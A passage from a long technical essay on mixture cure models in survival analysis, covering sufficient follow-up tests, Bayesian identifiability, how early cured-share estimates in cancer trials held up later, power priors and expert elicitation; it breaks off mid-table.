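Sufficient follow-up is itself an assumption about the tail of the event-time distribution. *Single-index mixture cure model under monotonicity constraints* (2022) explicitly assumes a finite threshold beyond which every survivor is cured. Exponential, Weibull and log-normal distributions have no latest event time, so follow-up under these distributions is never sufficient in the strict sense. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) calls the strict condition unrealistic, and newer methods allow a small share of the susceptible to remain event-free.

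*A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues, 2026) converts such a tolerance into a number of years. If at most a share ε of the susceptible may remain event-free, the study must last until S_u(t) = ε. For a Weibull distribution with shape a and scale b, that time is b(−ln ε)^(1/a), and for an exponential it is −ln(ε)/λ. With a tolerance of 5%, the study needs 30 years if nobody is cured and the rate is 0.10, but 14 years if half are cured and the rate is 0.21. One year of data cannot separate these two cases, so it cannot determine the required follow-up. The formula is more useful when the latency comes from older and longer studies. With a tolerance of 2.25%, registry estimates cited by Maller and colleagues range from 2.6 years for pancreatic cancer to 25.2 years for salivary gland cancer.

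Tests of sufficient follow-up check for a long plateau. The version that Maller and colleagues describe takes the time from the last event to the end of follow-up and counts the other events in a period of the same length just before the last event. If the curve was still falling at the end, that period is short and contains few events. If follow-up were insufficient, a large sample with uniformly distributed censoring times would have ten or more such events only about 5% of the time, so a count that high leads the analyst to reject the hypothesis of insufficient follow-up.

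These tests have several weaknesses. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes* (2023) showed in simulations that an earlier version of the test declares follow-up sufficient too often. The survival curve can also level off during the study and fall again afterwards, as with the wave-shaped hazard that Putter and Andersen simulated. Silva-Resende and colleagues take sufficiency as the null hypothesis, so a small study with little information will usually pass. Their test compares the final height of the Kaplan–Meier curve with the cured share from a fitted parametric model. Their simulations fixed the latency parameters at their true values, which an analyst with a short study doesn't know.

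Mudunkotuwa and colleagues recommend RECeUS, a diagnostic that does not use hypothesis tests. It accepts a cure model if the model fits better than models without a cured share, the estimated cured share exceeds 2.5%, and the ratio of S_u to S at the end of follow-up is below 5%. In the half-cured account, the ratio is 89% after one year and 22% after ten, and it drops below 5% only after about 17 years. This is suitably cautious, but the ratio comes from the fitted model, so it will be too low if the model overestimates the event rate among the susceptible.

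Other methods try to correct the estimate instead. In 2019, Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom proposed extrapolating the last part of the Kaplan–Meier curve. Their method compares the drops over two successive periods, each longer than the one before by the same factor. If the curve fell by 6 percentage points and then by 4, the method assumes that later drops will keep shrinking by a third, which adds up to another 8 points. In a simulation by Ibi and Omori, where the true cured share was 20%, this correction reduced the average estimate from 38% to 34%, and Ibi and Omori's own variant reduced it to 36%. For 312 patients with a chronic liver disease, the uncorrected estimate was 34%, and the two corrected ones were 21% and 29%. It is not surprising that the corrections disagree, since each replaces a parametric latency model with another assumption about the unseen tail.

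### Can a Bayesian ignore the problem?

Dennis Lindley, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, thought that unidentified parameters cause no real difficulty because, as Florens and Simoni recount his argument, a proper prior always gives a well-defined posterior. *Causal Inference* (2017) attributes to him the stronger claim that all parameters are identifiable in Bayesian analysis, and adds that Bayesians have not reached a consensus. A blog post for users of the Stan software, *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* (2014), likewise calls a model identified, in the broadest sense, if its posterior is proper.

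There is a good case for using a prior even when the trial was short, because a doctor advising a patient still has to use some probability of cure. A posterior consistently combines the trial results with what the doctor already had reason to believe.

Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, accepts that Bayesian analysis is always possible with a proper prior but warns that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior. Two analysts with different priors can ordinarily expect enough data to bring them to agreement, but more data of the same kind won't reduce their disagreement about an unidentified parameter.

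*Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (Gustafson, 2020) rewrites a model in terms of two sets of parameters. The first fully determines the distribution of the data, and the second does not affect it. Data can determine the first set exactly, but conditional on that set, the posterior for the second is the same as its prior. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) proves the corresponding result for large samples, where the data locate the identification region and the prior determines the distribution within it.

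Suppose that the one-year study has an unlimited number of subjects and that the latency distribution is unrestricted. Let F_u be the share of the susceptible who have the event within the year, and suppose an analyst puts independent flat priors on π and F_u. The data fix (1 − π)F_u at 0.095. By the same change of variables as before, the posterior density of π is proportional to 1/(1 − π) between 0 and 90.5%. Its mean is 62%, and its 95% interval runs from 6% to 90%. If nobody is in fact cured, this interval excludes the true value of zero, and it will do so in every such study, however large.

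Gustafson (2012), in *On the behaviour of Bayesian credible intervals in partially identified models*, examines when a credible interval misses the true value. The interval does not shrink to a point as the sample grows, and it is expected to miss true values that fit poorly with the prior. It may therefore miss a cured share near the edge of the range the data allow, and a cured share of zero is always at that edge.

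A poor prior can cause a larger error when the region is wider. Gustafson's 2020 paper uses an HIV survey of 787 people, with 52 positive results, 699 negative and 36 missing. Whatever the missing results were, the share of positives in the sample is between 6.6% and 11.2%, so a poor prior can cause only a small error. By contrast, after one year of the cure study, the region covers nine tenths of the range from 0 to 100%.

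Averaging over models doesn't avoid the problem. In the HIV example, Gustafson gave equal prior probability to a model in which results are missing at random and a model without that restriction. The data raised the probability of the first to 79%, even though they cannot show whether results are missing at random. The probability rose only because the two models' priors led to different predictions about how many results would be missing. Comparing a cure model with an ordinary survival model after short follow-up can favor one of them in the same way.

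Lindley is right that the posterior is valid, but as Poirier and Gustafson point out, little of it may come from the data. When follow-up is short, their point matters more in practice than Lindley's, because readers of a trial report usually take a posterior for the cured share as a finding. One response is to show how the answer varies with the prior. *Estimation Under Ambiguity* does this formally, by defining a set of priors around a benchmark and choosing the estimate that performs best under the least favourable prior in the set. Evidence from outside the study, such as expert judgement or earlier trials, can narrow that set.

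A forecast for the second year hardly depends on the cured share. Under the two accounts of the first year, 9.5% and 8.5% of those still event-free will have the event in the second year. The cured share matters much more over 20 years from the start, by which time the two accounts predict that 86% and 49% of all subjects will have had the event.

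## How early estimates of the cured share held up with longer follow-up

Researchers have analysed some trials twice, first when the results came out and again after several more years of follow-up. Comparing the two analyses shows how much early cure model estimates can differ from later ones.

### Six leukaemia trials

In *Bias in Mean Survival From Fitting Cure Models With Limited Follow-Up*, Othus, Bansal and colleagues (2020) fitted parametric survival models with and without a cured share to early and later data from six trials run by the leukaemia committee of SWOG, a US cancer research network. The early data were those the committee received when each trial was unblinded, and the later data had 3 to 10 years more follow-up. SWOG's *A Phase II Trial of Azacitidine Plus Gemtuzumab Ozogamicin* lists the comparison among the publications from S0703, which tested the two drugs in patients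 aged 60 and over with acute myeloid leukaemia, so S0703 was probably one of the six trials.

In four of the six trials, the mixture cure model gave a higher mean survival with the early data than with the later data. The early estimate was lower in one trial and changed little in the other. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues take this to mean that the direction of the error is unpredictable. Six trials are too few to tell whether the model tends to overestimate. Four overestimates out of five errors suggest that it does, but if errors were equally likely in both directions, at least four of five would be overestimates 19% of the time.

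The comparison uses mean survival in years, which magnifies errors in the cured share. If cured patients live another 25 years on average and the others live two, raising the cured share from 30% to 40% raises the mean from 8.9 years to 11.2. The mean also depends on the latency distribution, so a stable mean does not prove that the cured share was stable.

Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite two simulation studies in which early estimates differed substantially from later ones. One simulated a trial with a known cured share: 15% of patients would never have their disease progress. A mixture cure model estimated this share at 43% (95% interval 30–57%) after 40 months and at 15% after 153 months. With complete follow-up, the estimate was 0% with an interval of 0–100%, presumably because cured patients eventually die of other causes and the plateau disappears. For overall survival in the same simulation,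 the early estimate was too low.

### Drug appraisals

Agencies that decide which drugs a health service will pay for compare costs and benefits over patients' whole lives, so they have to extrapolate survival beyond the observed follow-up. The results can depend heavily on the choice of model. For axicabtagene ciloleucel, a cell therapy for large B-cell lymphoma, estimated mean survival is 2.0 years with a Weibull model without a cured share and 15.7 years with a Weibull mixture cure model, although the two fit the observed data about equally well.

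Cure models fitted to the first year of a trial of this therapy accurately predicted survival at four years, while models without a cured share did not. Cure models also predicted survival better for ipilimumab, a melanoma drug, when the early data covered three years.

Appraisals by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, provide a less selective sample. Ten of its appraisals of immune checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack tumours, can be checked against later data from the same trials. Most standard models without a cured share underestimated later survival in seven of the ten appraisals, while most cure models did so in four. But cure models produced the most extreme overestimates, usually in small trials with short follow-up, where a few patients at the end of the survival curve formed the apparent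 plateau. Still, in seven appraisals at least one cure model was among the three most accurate models halfway through the additional follow-up.

Accuracy also depends on whether follow-up lasts until the point of cure. Using Danish cancer registry data, *Estimating the loss of lifetime function* found that models assuming cure by the end of follow-up gave good estimates when patients had reached that point, but could be badly biased when they had not.

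In 2018 NICE recommended tisagenlecleucel, a cell therapy for children and young adults with a form of leukaemia, only for temporary funding while more evidence came in. According to slides for the 2024 review, the curves in pooled studies levelled off at around 32 months, which NICE described as "suggesting cure". After data collection ended in June 2023, NICE's *Tisagenlecleucel for treating relapsed or refractory B-cell acute lymphoblastic leukaemia* (2024) recommended the drug for routine use. That is encouraging, but the decision also depended on a commercial agreement about the price, listed at £282,000, so it does not show that an early estimate of the cured share was accurate.

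### A lymphoma trial after 15 years

Doctors have traditionally considered advanced follicular lymphoma incurable because patients relapse late. Shadman, LeBlanc and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment of Follicular Lymphoma With CHOP and Anti-CD20 Therapy*, tested that view with the SWOG trial S0016, which enrolled patients between 2001 and 2008. The 531 eligible patients received chemotherapy plus either the antibody rituximab or a radioactive antibody. Median follow-up was 15.5 years, far longer than in most trials that use cure models.

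The researchers fitted a mixture cure model with log-normal latency. They assumed that cured patients die at the same rate as people of the same age and sex in the general population, so that deaths from other causes would not count as evidence against a cure. The estimated cured share was 42% (95% interval 33–52%). In the rituximab arm, which is closer to current practice, the estimate was 35%.

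The trial required annual scans for only seven years, so some later relapses may have gone unnoticed. Shadman and colleagues tested the possible effect by adding hypothetical relapses to the data. Assuming the trial had missed half of all progressions after year ten, they estimated a cured share of 34%. A flexible spline model of the promotion-time type gave 48%. Even after 15 years of follow-up, reasonable changes to the data or the model can shift the estimate from about a third to about a half.

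The article also reports varying the maximum follow-up time, but it gives no cured shares for the shorter periods. The yearly progression rates are a rough substitute. They averaged 6.8% in the first five years, 2.3% in the next five, 1.1% in years 10 to 15 and 0.6% in years 15 to 20. If these are shares of all the patients who started, which agrees with the reported 15-year incidence, they add up to 34% with progression by year 5, about 46% by year 10, 51% by year 15 and 54% by year 20. An analyst who counted everyone without progression as cured would have reported a cured share of 66% at five years and 49% at fifteen.

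A parametric model can do better than this, but it relies heavily on the assumed shape. Log-normal latency distributions can match the progression totals at years 5 and 10 both with nobody cured and with 42% cured. With nobody cured, the model predicts that 52% of patients will have progressed by year 15 and 57% by year 20, compared with 50% and 53% if 42% are cured. The observed totals are in between, and with 531 patients the standard error at year 15 is about two percentage points, so these totals alone cannot show whether anyone is cured. The predictions differ more in the first year, at 13% with nobody cured and 8% with 42% cured, so much of the evidence about a plateau decades later may come from early relapses.

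The difference between the two versions is smaller for patients than it sounds. They predict that 36% and 45% of patients would still be free of progression thirty years after treatment, when the typical patient would be about 84. Shadman and colleagues define cure as having no chance of recurrence within a patient's expected lifespan, and if relapse is very slow, many patients come close to meeting that definition.

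### Correcting the final height of the curve

Longer follow-up is expensive, so statisticians have tried to correct early estimates instead. Ibi and Omori tested two versions of the correction that extrapolates from the last drops of the Kaplan–Meier curve. Both versions use bootstrapping to choose a tuning number that sets how far back to look. Bootstrapping means drawing many new samples from the original data and repeating the estimate on each. Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom's version uses the mean of 200 bootstrap estimates, while Ibi and Omori's uses the median, which extreme values affect less.

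The simulations used exponential event times, true cured shares from 20% to 50%, and 1,000 repetitions of each setting. Follow-up always ended at 3,000 days. The event rate among the susceptible varied, so the share of them who had not yet had the event by then also varied widely. With a true cured share of 20%, the average estimates were as follows.

| Susceptible still event-free at the end | No correction | Mean-based correction | Median-based correction |
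|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 37.9% | 34.2% | 36.2% |
| About 2% | 21.5% | 20.2% | 20.7% |
| Under 0.01% | 20.0% | 19.9% | 19.9% |

The median-based correction removed about half of a small bias when 2% of susceptible people had not yet had the event, but only a tenth of a large bias when 22% had not. With that shorter follow-up and a true cured share of 50%, it lowered the estimate from 61.1% to 59.9%. The mean-based correction removed a fifth of the large bias, though its estimates varied more from sample to sample.

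Both corrections work only if the curve's drops are already shrinking when follow-up ends. In the middle row they are, with the true curve falling by 11.9 percentage points between days 1,080 and 1,800 and by 6.1 between days 1,800 and 3,000. In the top row, the drops over the same periods are 14.1 and 14.7 points, so there is no shrinking trend to extrapolate. Ibi and Omori designed their version for the middle case and warn that analysts must consider carefully when to use it.

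### Checks before fitting a cure model

Mudunkotuwa and colleagues recommend checking whether a data set suits a cure model before using one to analyze it. The first step is to ask clinicians whether a cure is plausible and how often late relapses happen. A convention such as calling patients cured after five years is not a substitute for this check, because it does not show whether a particular study lasted long enough.

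The second step is to check whether the Kaplan–Meier curve has a long plateau above zero and whether events become less frequent before it. The size of the last steps can be misleading because few patients remain under observation by then, so each event produces a larger step even if events are becoming rarer.

Mudunkotuwa and colleagues demonstrate the remaining checks, which are numerical, on data from 261 patients in one arm of S1203, a leukaemia trial with up to 7.3 years of follow-up. An event was death, relapse or failure to reach remission. They compare models using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that falls with better fit and rises with extra parameters, so lower values are better.

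| Check | Requirement | Result in S1203 |
|---|---|---|
| Final height of the curve | Too high to be consistent with no cured share, given sample size and censoring | 32.7% |
| Events in the window before the last event | At least 10 | 19 |
| AIC | Lowest for a cure model | 588.8, against 610.1 for the best model without a cured share |
| Estimated cured share | Above 2.5% | 32.2% |
| S_u divided by S at the end of follow-up | Below 5% | 0.6% |

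The first two rows are tests that Maller and Zhou developed in the 1990s, though the second uses a more recent threshold. The last three rows make up RECeUS. S1203 passes every test, and its plateau lasts more than two and a half years after the last event.

The length of the window in the second test depends on only two patients, the one with the last event and the one with the longest follow-up. In S1203, the last event came on day 1,679 and the longest follow-up was 2,659 days, so the window reaches back 980 days from the last event. If one more patient had relapsed on day 2,500, the window would have been 159 days long and contained only that relapse, and the result would have changed from sufficient to insufficient follow-up. The result also depends on the threshold, which would have been three events in S1203 instead of ten under the older, more lenient version of the test.

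RECeUS is less sensitive to single patients because it uses the whole fitted curve. Under the model fitted to S1203, its ratio would be 55% after one year and would fall below 5% after about 4.3 years, shortly before the last observed event. However, an analyst at year one would have to calculate the ratio from a much less certain fit. The AIC comparison has a similar weakness because AIC measures fit only to the data already collected. In the ten NICE appraisals, the models with the lowest AIC did not reliably predict later survival best.

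Changes in how a study collects data can also alter the result. HAP2HCT, a transplant study, followed its 48 patients actively for one year and less closely afterwards. The full 1.6 years of data showed little visible evidence of a cured share. When Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cut the data off at one year, both the curve and the numerical checks supported a cure model. They suspect uneven reporting after the first year. If patients who relapse are more likely to return to the clinic than those who stay well, late events will be over-represented. In S0016, the concern was instead that less frequent scans would miss relapses.

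Another data set, of 106 patients who had a second transplant, passed RECeUS with a maximum follow-up of 17.7 years and a median of only 0.84 years. Many patients in such a high-risk group have the event early, which can make the median short even when follow-up is good. But the end of the curve must be based on far fewer than 106 patients, which a check at the maximum time does not make obvious.

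All of these methods examine one group at a time. The existing proofs of the large-sample properties of a regression for the cured share require adequate follow-up at every combination of covariates, and few trials are large enough to check each combination separately. Researchers also haven't agreed on a limit for the share of susceptible patients who may not yet have had the event. Simulations support the 5% limit, but its theoretical justification is still incomplete.

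### Would Bayesian estimates have done better?

Most of this evidence is frequentist. Shadman and colleagues chose their model by AIC and fitted it by maximum likelihood, and Ibi and Omori's correction uses no prior. The tutorial's checks are also frequentist, and the six-trial comparison appears to be. One possible exception is *The Use of Mixture Cure Models in Survival Extrapolations*, which compared early and later data from three cancer trials and selected its models with a criterion usually calculated from posterior draws. Another is *A Bayesian Hierarchical Mixture Cure Modelling Framework to Utilize Multiple Survival Datasets*, which reanalysed the melanoma trial CheckMate 067.

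A Bayesian fit with the same latency distribution uses the same likelihood, so a weak prior would not have prevented the errors above. A strong prior would have made the estimates change less between the early and late analyses, but that would not show that they were accurate. For example, an analyst certain in advance that 40% of patients were cured would report 40% both times.

Bayesian theory predicts that, if the prior and the latency distribution are right, the posterior mean of the cured share may rise or fall with longer follow-up in any single trial but should not change on average over many trials. If early posterior means were too high in trial after trial, that would be evidence that the analysts' priors favoured cure too strongly or that their latency distributions gave too little probability to late events. Maximum likelihood estimates need not have this property, so the four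 overestimates in the six leukaemia trials are weak evidence about whether a Bayesian analysis with well-chosen priors would also have started too high. Testing the prediction would require early and late posteriors from a large set of trials, with the priors fixed before the later data arrived.

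## Informative priors from experts, earlier trials and related groups

When a trial's follow-up is too short to determine the cured share, the analyst needs outside information, which can come from earlier trials, related groups or experts. The analyst must also decide how much weight to give this information, and that decision can change the estimated share considerably.

### Borrowing from an earlier trial

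One way to borrow from an earlier trial is the power prior described earlier:

prior(parameters) ∝ L(parameters | earlier data)^a0 × initial prior(parameters)

The power prior weights each patient in the earlier trial as a fraction a0 of a current patient, so the earlier trial has no influence at a0 = 0 and full weight at a0 = 1. In the mixture cure model, the power prior is improper unless the initial prior on the cured share is proper.

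Researchers have paired three melanoma trials in two ways. Chen, Ibrahim and Sinha (1999) used E1673, with 650 patients, as the earlier trial and E1684, with 284, as the current one. Tong analysed the same pair. Later work usually treats E1684 as the earlier trial and E1690 as the current one.

Tong fitted the promotion-time model, in which the covariates act on ln θ, the logarithm of the average number of dangerous cells. With a log-logistic distribution for the cells' times, the estimates changed as follows (posterior standard deviations in brackets):

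| a0 | Age, per year | Women compared with men | Not fully active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 (0.004) | −0.13 (0.12) | −0.20 (0.26) |
| 0.29 | 0.010 (0.003) | −0.23 (0.10) | 0.00 (0.18) |
| 1 | 0.012 (0.002) | −0.31 (0.07) | 0.14 (0.13) |

If 30% of men are cured, a coefficient of −0.13 implies that 35% of otherwise similar women are cured, and −0.31 implies 41%. The direction of the difference is uncertain from E1684 alone, but with full borrowing the 95% interval for the coefficient runs from −0.45 to −0.17. Full borrowing adds the 393 deaths in E1673 to the 174 in E1684. Roughly tripling the deaths should reduce the standard deviation from 0.12 to about 0.07, which is close to the observed value.

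The last coefficient changes sign. In E1684 alone, patients who were not fully active at the start seemed to do slightly better, which is implausible, but there were only 31 of them. E1673 had 89 such patients, and they did worse. Tong also tried Weibull, Gompertz and gamma distributions. At a0 = 0.29, the coefficient for women was −0.23 or −0.24 with these three and the original distribution.

### Estimating the weight

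The value 0.29 is a posterior mean, because Tong treated a0 as unknown and gave it a Beta prior with about 98% of its mass above 0.99. Another of Tong's priors, centred on one half with nearly all its mass between 0.4 and 0.6, gave a posterior mean of only 0.03.

These low values come from the way Tong, like Chen, Ibrahim and Sinha, wrote the prior, and do not show that the trials disagreed. The likelihood of several hundred observations is tiny, and Tong's results imply that its logarithm for E1673 is about −1,400. Raising a0 by 0.1 therefore multiplies the joint density by e^(−140), however well the two trials agree. The result also depends on the unit of time, because a density per month is one twelfth of a density per year. If Tong had measured time in months, the posterior mean of 0.29 would have been about 0.17.

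The remedy is to divide the power prior by its total mass at each value of a0. Changing a0 then changes the shape of the prior on the other parameters but not its total mass. *On the normalized power prior* (2020) repeated the 1999 analysis with this correction and proper initial priors. The posterior mean of a0 was between 0.41 and 0.49 under three of the four priors on a0 and 1.00 under the fourth. The sex coefficient was between −0.31 and −0.36. The 95% intervals for age and sex excluded zero, unlike those from the uncorrected version.

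The normalised version still depends heavily on the prior on a0, since two trials provide only one comparison for learning how much trials differ. Under one of the four priors, the 95% interval for a0 ran from 0.19 to 0.94. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2023) applied the method to E1684 and E1690 using logistic regression, where the treatment coefficients were −0.423 and 0.098 respectively. Compared with a flat prior on a0, a prior designed to minimise squared error led to more borrowing from E1684, and one based on a different criterion led to less.

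### When the earlier patients differed

E1684 and E1690 had the same entry criteria, and their patients were closely matched in age, sex, tumour depth and stage. Yet overall survival in the observation arm was much better in E1690. Ibrahim and colleagues fitted a mixture cure model to each trial separately and estimated that 25% of patients in that arm were cured in E1684 (95% interval 12–41%) and 49% in E1690 (36–60%). Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 80 pairs of trials.

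They then used E1684 as the earlier trial in a power prior for E1690, with these results for overall survival:

| a0 | Cured share, observation | Cured share, interferon | Hazard ratio, observation to interferon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (42–58%) | 50% (42–58%) | 1.01 |
| 0.4 | 44% (36–51%) | 46% (38–54%) | 1.08 |
| 1 | 39% (32–46%) | 43% (36–50%) | 1.14 |

With full borrowing, the interval for the observation arm is slightly narrower than without borrowing, but it excludes the estimate from each trial alone. The power prior assumes that earlier and current patients have the same cured share, so it averages the two groups' shares even when they differ. A smaller a0 reduces the resulting bias but does not remove it.

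Ibrahim and colleagues judged the trials compatible because the intervals for the hazard ratios overlapped. This is a reasonable check for borrowing a treatment effect, but not for borrowing the cured share of an untreated group. They chose a0 = 0.4 because it scored best on two measures of model fit. The same value scored best for relapse-free survival, where the two trials had similar treatment effects, and for overall survival, where they did not, so the scores probably did not reflect incompatibility.

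The cause of the gap remains unclear, but it may be that observation patients in E1690 received effective treatment after relapsing. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that they planned the joint analysis after seeing the conflicting results, and say that such an analysis should be specified in the trial protocol.

### Borrowing between related groups

A hierarchical model estimates from the data how similar several groups are, and so how much each should influence the others. *A Bayesian Hierarchical Mixture Cure Modelling Framework to Utilize Multiple Survival Datasets* applies this to CheckMate 067, a trial of 945 patients with metastatic melanoma who received ipilimumab, nivolumab or both. The related groups are two endpoints in the same patients, overall survival and survival without disease progression. Half of the ipilimumab patients had progressed or died within 2.9 months, but it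 took 20 months for half of them to die. After a year of follow-up, the progression data may therefore help estimate a plateau that the survival curve has not yet reached.

For drug k and endpoint j, the model is

log-odds(π_kj) ~ Normal(ν_k, σ_k²)

where ν_k is the central log-odds of cure for the drug and σ_k measures how far the endpoints differ. If σ_k is zero, both endpoints have the same cured share, and if it is very large, the model is close to two separate analyses. The central cured share has the narrow prior described earlier, with a mean just under 0.5 and about a 10% chance of exceeding 0.6.

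With all 60 months of data, the hierarchical and separate models gave almost the same results. The researchers then censored every patient at 12 or 30 months to recreate earlier versions of the data. At 12 months, the separate models underestimated the cured share for overall survival with exponential latency and overestimated it with log-normal latency. The hierarchical exponential model was already close to its 60-month estimates for all three treatments, with narrower intervals than the separate exponential model. The hierarchical log-normal model overestimated the cured share just as the separate one did, so borrowing between endpoints did not correct a poor choice of latency distribution.

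The success of the exponential version also depended on a strong assumption. For the 12-month analysis, the researchers gave σ_k an exponential prior with mean 1/55, which forces the two endpoints to have nearly the same cured share. An earlier non-Bayesian analysis of the 60-month data had found clear differences:

| Treatment | Cured share, overall survival | Cured share, survival without progression |
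|---|---|---|
| Ipilimumab | 16–26% | 9–13% |
| Nivolumab | 38–46% | 29–33% |
| Both | 49–54% | 38–40% |

The ranges cover several latency distributions. For shares near 45%, a gap of ten percentage points or more has a probability of about 1 in 10,000 under the 12-month prior. But such gaps should be expected, because a patient whose disease progresses may still survive for many years after a second treatment. The 12-month estimates were judged "accurate" only against later estimates from the same model.

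A simulation study in the same article shows which prior information is most useful by varying the priors on the latency distribution and the cured share. The weak prior on the cured share was centred on 50%, roughly twice the true value. The average errors, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Prior on latency | Prior on cured share | Hierarchical model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
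| Informative | Weak | 0–7 | 3–13 |
| Weak | Informative | 4–12 | 0–3 |
| Weak | Weak | 11–20 | 12–21 |

The hierarchical model helped most when the analyst knew the latency well but knew little about the cured share. When the latency was uncertain, it did worse than separate models that had a good prior on the cured share.

When follow-up is short, the data determine little more than the product of the uncured share and the event rate among uncured patients, so good information about that rate nearly determines the cured share. Data on how quickly uncured patients relapse may therefore be more useful than an opinion about how many patients are cured, provided the new treatment does not change that speed.

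### What to ask experts

An analyst can ask a doctor what share of patients will never relapse, or what share will be relapse-free at a stated late date. The answer to the first question converts directly into a prior on π. But nobody has observed that share, and later data can't show that the doctor was wrong until follow-up is very long. Doctors may also mean different things by "never", depending on whether they count deaths from other causes.

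The answer to the second question is a judgement about π + (1 − π)S_u(t), so it restricts the cured share and the latency distribution together. In the one-year study described earlier, assuming that nobody is cured fits the data about as well as assuming that half are, but the predicted share event-free at 20 years is 14% under the first assumption and 51% under the second. An expert who can say which figure is more plausible supplies most of the information the study lacks. The expert needs to be asked about a late enough date, because the two predictions differ by only one percentage point at two years.

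In either case, the analyst needs a range as well as a best guess. Pitt and Goudie (2026), in *A Bayesian Prevalence Incidence Cure model for estimating survival*, ask for ratios between groups because they expect experts to find these easier than regression coefficients. Their model divides patients into three groups: those who have already had the event when the study begins, those who will have it later, and those who never will. If an expert is 95% sure that the ratio of the third group to the second lies between L and U, the ratio gets a log-normal prior, which means that its logarithm is normal with

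mean = (ln L + ln U)/2 and standard deviation = (ln U − ln L)/3.92

Pitt and Goudie applied the model to 2,614 eyes treated for diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the retina. The event was reaching good eyesight, so the "cured" were the eyes that never responded to treatment. Pitt and Goudie took a range of 0.05 to 0.5 from earlier studies for the ratio of non-responders to later responders, and the same range for the ratio of eyes that already had good sight to later responders. On the log scale, the formula gives a mean of −1.84 and a standard deviation of 0.59, but the published standard deviation is 0.41, which would correspond to a narrower range of 0.07 to 0.35.

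They estimated that 18% of eyes would never respond and that 33% had good sight from the start. That leaves 49% that responded later, so the ratio of eyes with good sight at the start to later responders was 0.67, well outside the supposed 95% range. The mistake did little harm because nearly every eye was tested at the start, and the data overwhelmed the prior. With short follow-up, an equally wrong range for the cured share could have decided the result.

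In their simulations, the true cured share was 75.5%. With 40 patients, an informative prior taken from a similar but older group gave an average estimate of 72.7%, and a vague prior gave 66.8%. A narrow prior centred on equal numbers in the three groups gave 51.8%, and its 95% interval excluded the true share in all 500 simulations. With 400 patients, the vague prior did better than the informative one, whose intervals contained the true share only 77% of the time.

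### An elicitation checked against five-year survival

Cope, Ayers and colleagues (2019), in *Integrating expert opinion with clinical trial data to extrapolate long-term survival*, asked seven specialists to estimate survival after tisagenlecleucel, the cell therapy for childhood leukaemia that NICE reviewed. The trial, ELIANA, had published survival data for only a year and a half. The specialists first read a common summary of the evidence and did a practice exercise. Each then gave an upper plausible limit, a lower plausible limit and finally the most likely value for survival at two, three, four and five years. Setting the limits first makes people less likely to anchor on a single number and add too narrow a range around it.

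The researchers converted each expert's answers into death rates between successive dates, added these to the trial data and fitted a survival curve. They then averaged the seven curves. The experts also agreed in an anonymous online discussion that a Gompertz distribution was most suitable. The combined predictions were as follows.

| Years after treatment | Predicted survival | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
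| 2 | 67.5% | 49.5–83.1% |
| 3 | 61.1% | 39.5–81.3% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 31.5–80.7% |
| 5 | 54.9% | 24.5–80.5% |

With longer follow-up, two-year survival was 66%. The manufacturer, Novartis (2022), reported that 55% of patients were alive after five years, and Medthority's *Novartis five-year Kymriah data show durable remission and long-term survival* (2022) gives a 95% interval of 43–66% for that figure.

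The experts' estimates explain only part of the striking agreement at five years. The Gompertz curve fitted without those estimates gave similar central values, and adding them mainly narrowed its intervals. At two years, most of the experts had been too pessimistic. Their choice of the Gompertz distribution may have mattered more than their estimates. The prediction interval at five years was also so wide that it would have included almost any plausible result.

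These experts' curve implies a cured share, although nobody asked them for one. The predicted drops after year two are 6.4, 3.9 and 2.3 percentage points, each about 60% of the one before. If that pattern continued, survival would level off at about 51%. A Gompertz curve with a falling hazard is the promotion-time model with a constant hazard per cell, so by choosing it the experts also chose a cure model. Five-year survival of 55% is consistent with that plateau, but also with a curve that keeps falling slowly.

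Ayers, Cope and colleagues (2022), in *Structured expert elicitation to inform long-term survival extrapolations using alternative parametric distributions*, used a later final date for a cell therapy for multiple myeloma. They had 13.3 months of follow-up and asked six experts about survival at three, five and ten years. A ten-year estimate gives more information about a plateau but takes longer to check.

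### Entering a judgement as data

The R package *survextrap* (Jackson, 2023) treats an elicited survival probability as if it came from an extra group of patients. If a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution describes an expert's uncertainty about the probability of surviving from time *u* to time *v*, the analyst adds to the likelihood *a* + *b* people alive at *u*, of whom *a* survive to *v*. Because the hazard is a flexible spline, the expert's judgement can change the late part of the curve without making the early part fit badly.

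Jackson demonstrates this on a trial of treatment for head and neck cancer with five years of follow-up. Jackson assumes that patients still alive 40 years after diagnosis die at about the same rate as other people of their age, 72% of whom survive the next year. A Beta(724, 276) distribution expresses this with a 95% interval of 70–75% and carries the same weight as data on 1,000 people. Reducing the weight to 100 people widens the interval to 63–80%.

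In this example the judgement hardly mattered, because few patients live beyond 20 years. Average survival over 40 years was 6.26 years with the judgement, 6.27 with a mixture cure model and 6.22 with no assumption of cure. Cancer registry data made a larger difference, raising the estimate of average survival over the first 20 years from 5.1 to 5.8 years and cutting the width of its interval by more than half. The judgement would matter much more in a disease where many patients survive.

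The main danger is treating experts' judgements as data from independent patients. If seven experts read the same summary and each gives an answer as informative as data from 100 patients, entering all seven answers as data counts their common evidence seven times. For a survival probability of 72%, the 95% interval would shrink from about ±9 percentage points to about ±3. Averaging the experts' curves, as Cope and colleagues did, avoids this overcounting and keeps the disagreement between experts in the final interval.

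### The sensitivity analysis to ask for

A reader can judge a Bayesian estimate of the cured share only by seeing how it changes with the prior and the latency distribution. Suppose a clinic examines 100 patients once, two years after treatment, and finds that 30 have relapsed. Consider three Weibull latency distributions, which all say that 22.5% of the susceptible relapse in the first year. Their hazards fall, stay constant and rise, with shape parameters of 0.7, 1 and 1.5, and they put the relapsed share of the susceptible at two years at 34%, 40% and 51%. Combining each with three priors gives nine posterior means for the cured share:

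| Prior on the cured share | Prior mean | Falling hazard | Constant hazard | Rising hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 9% | 15% | 31% |
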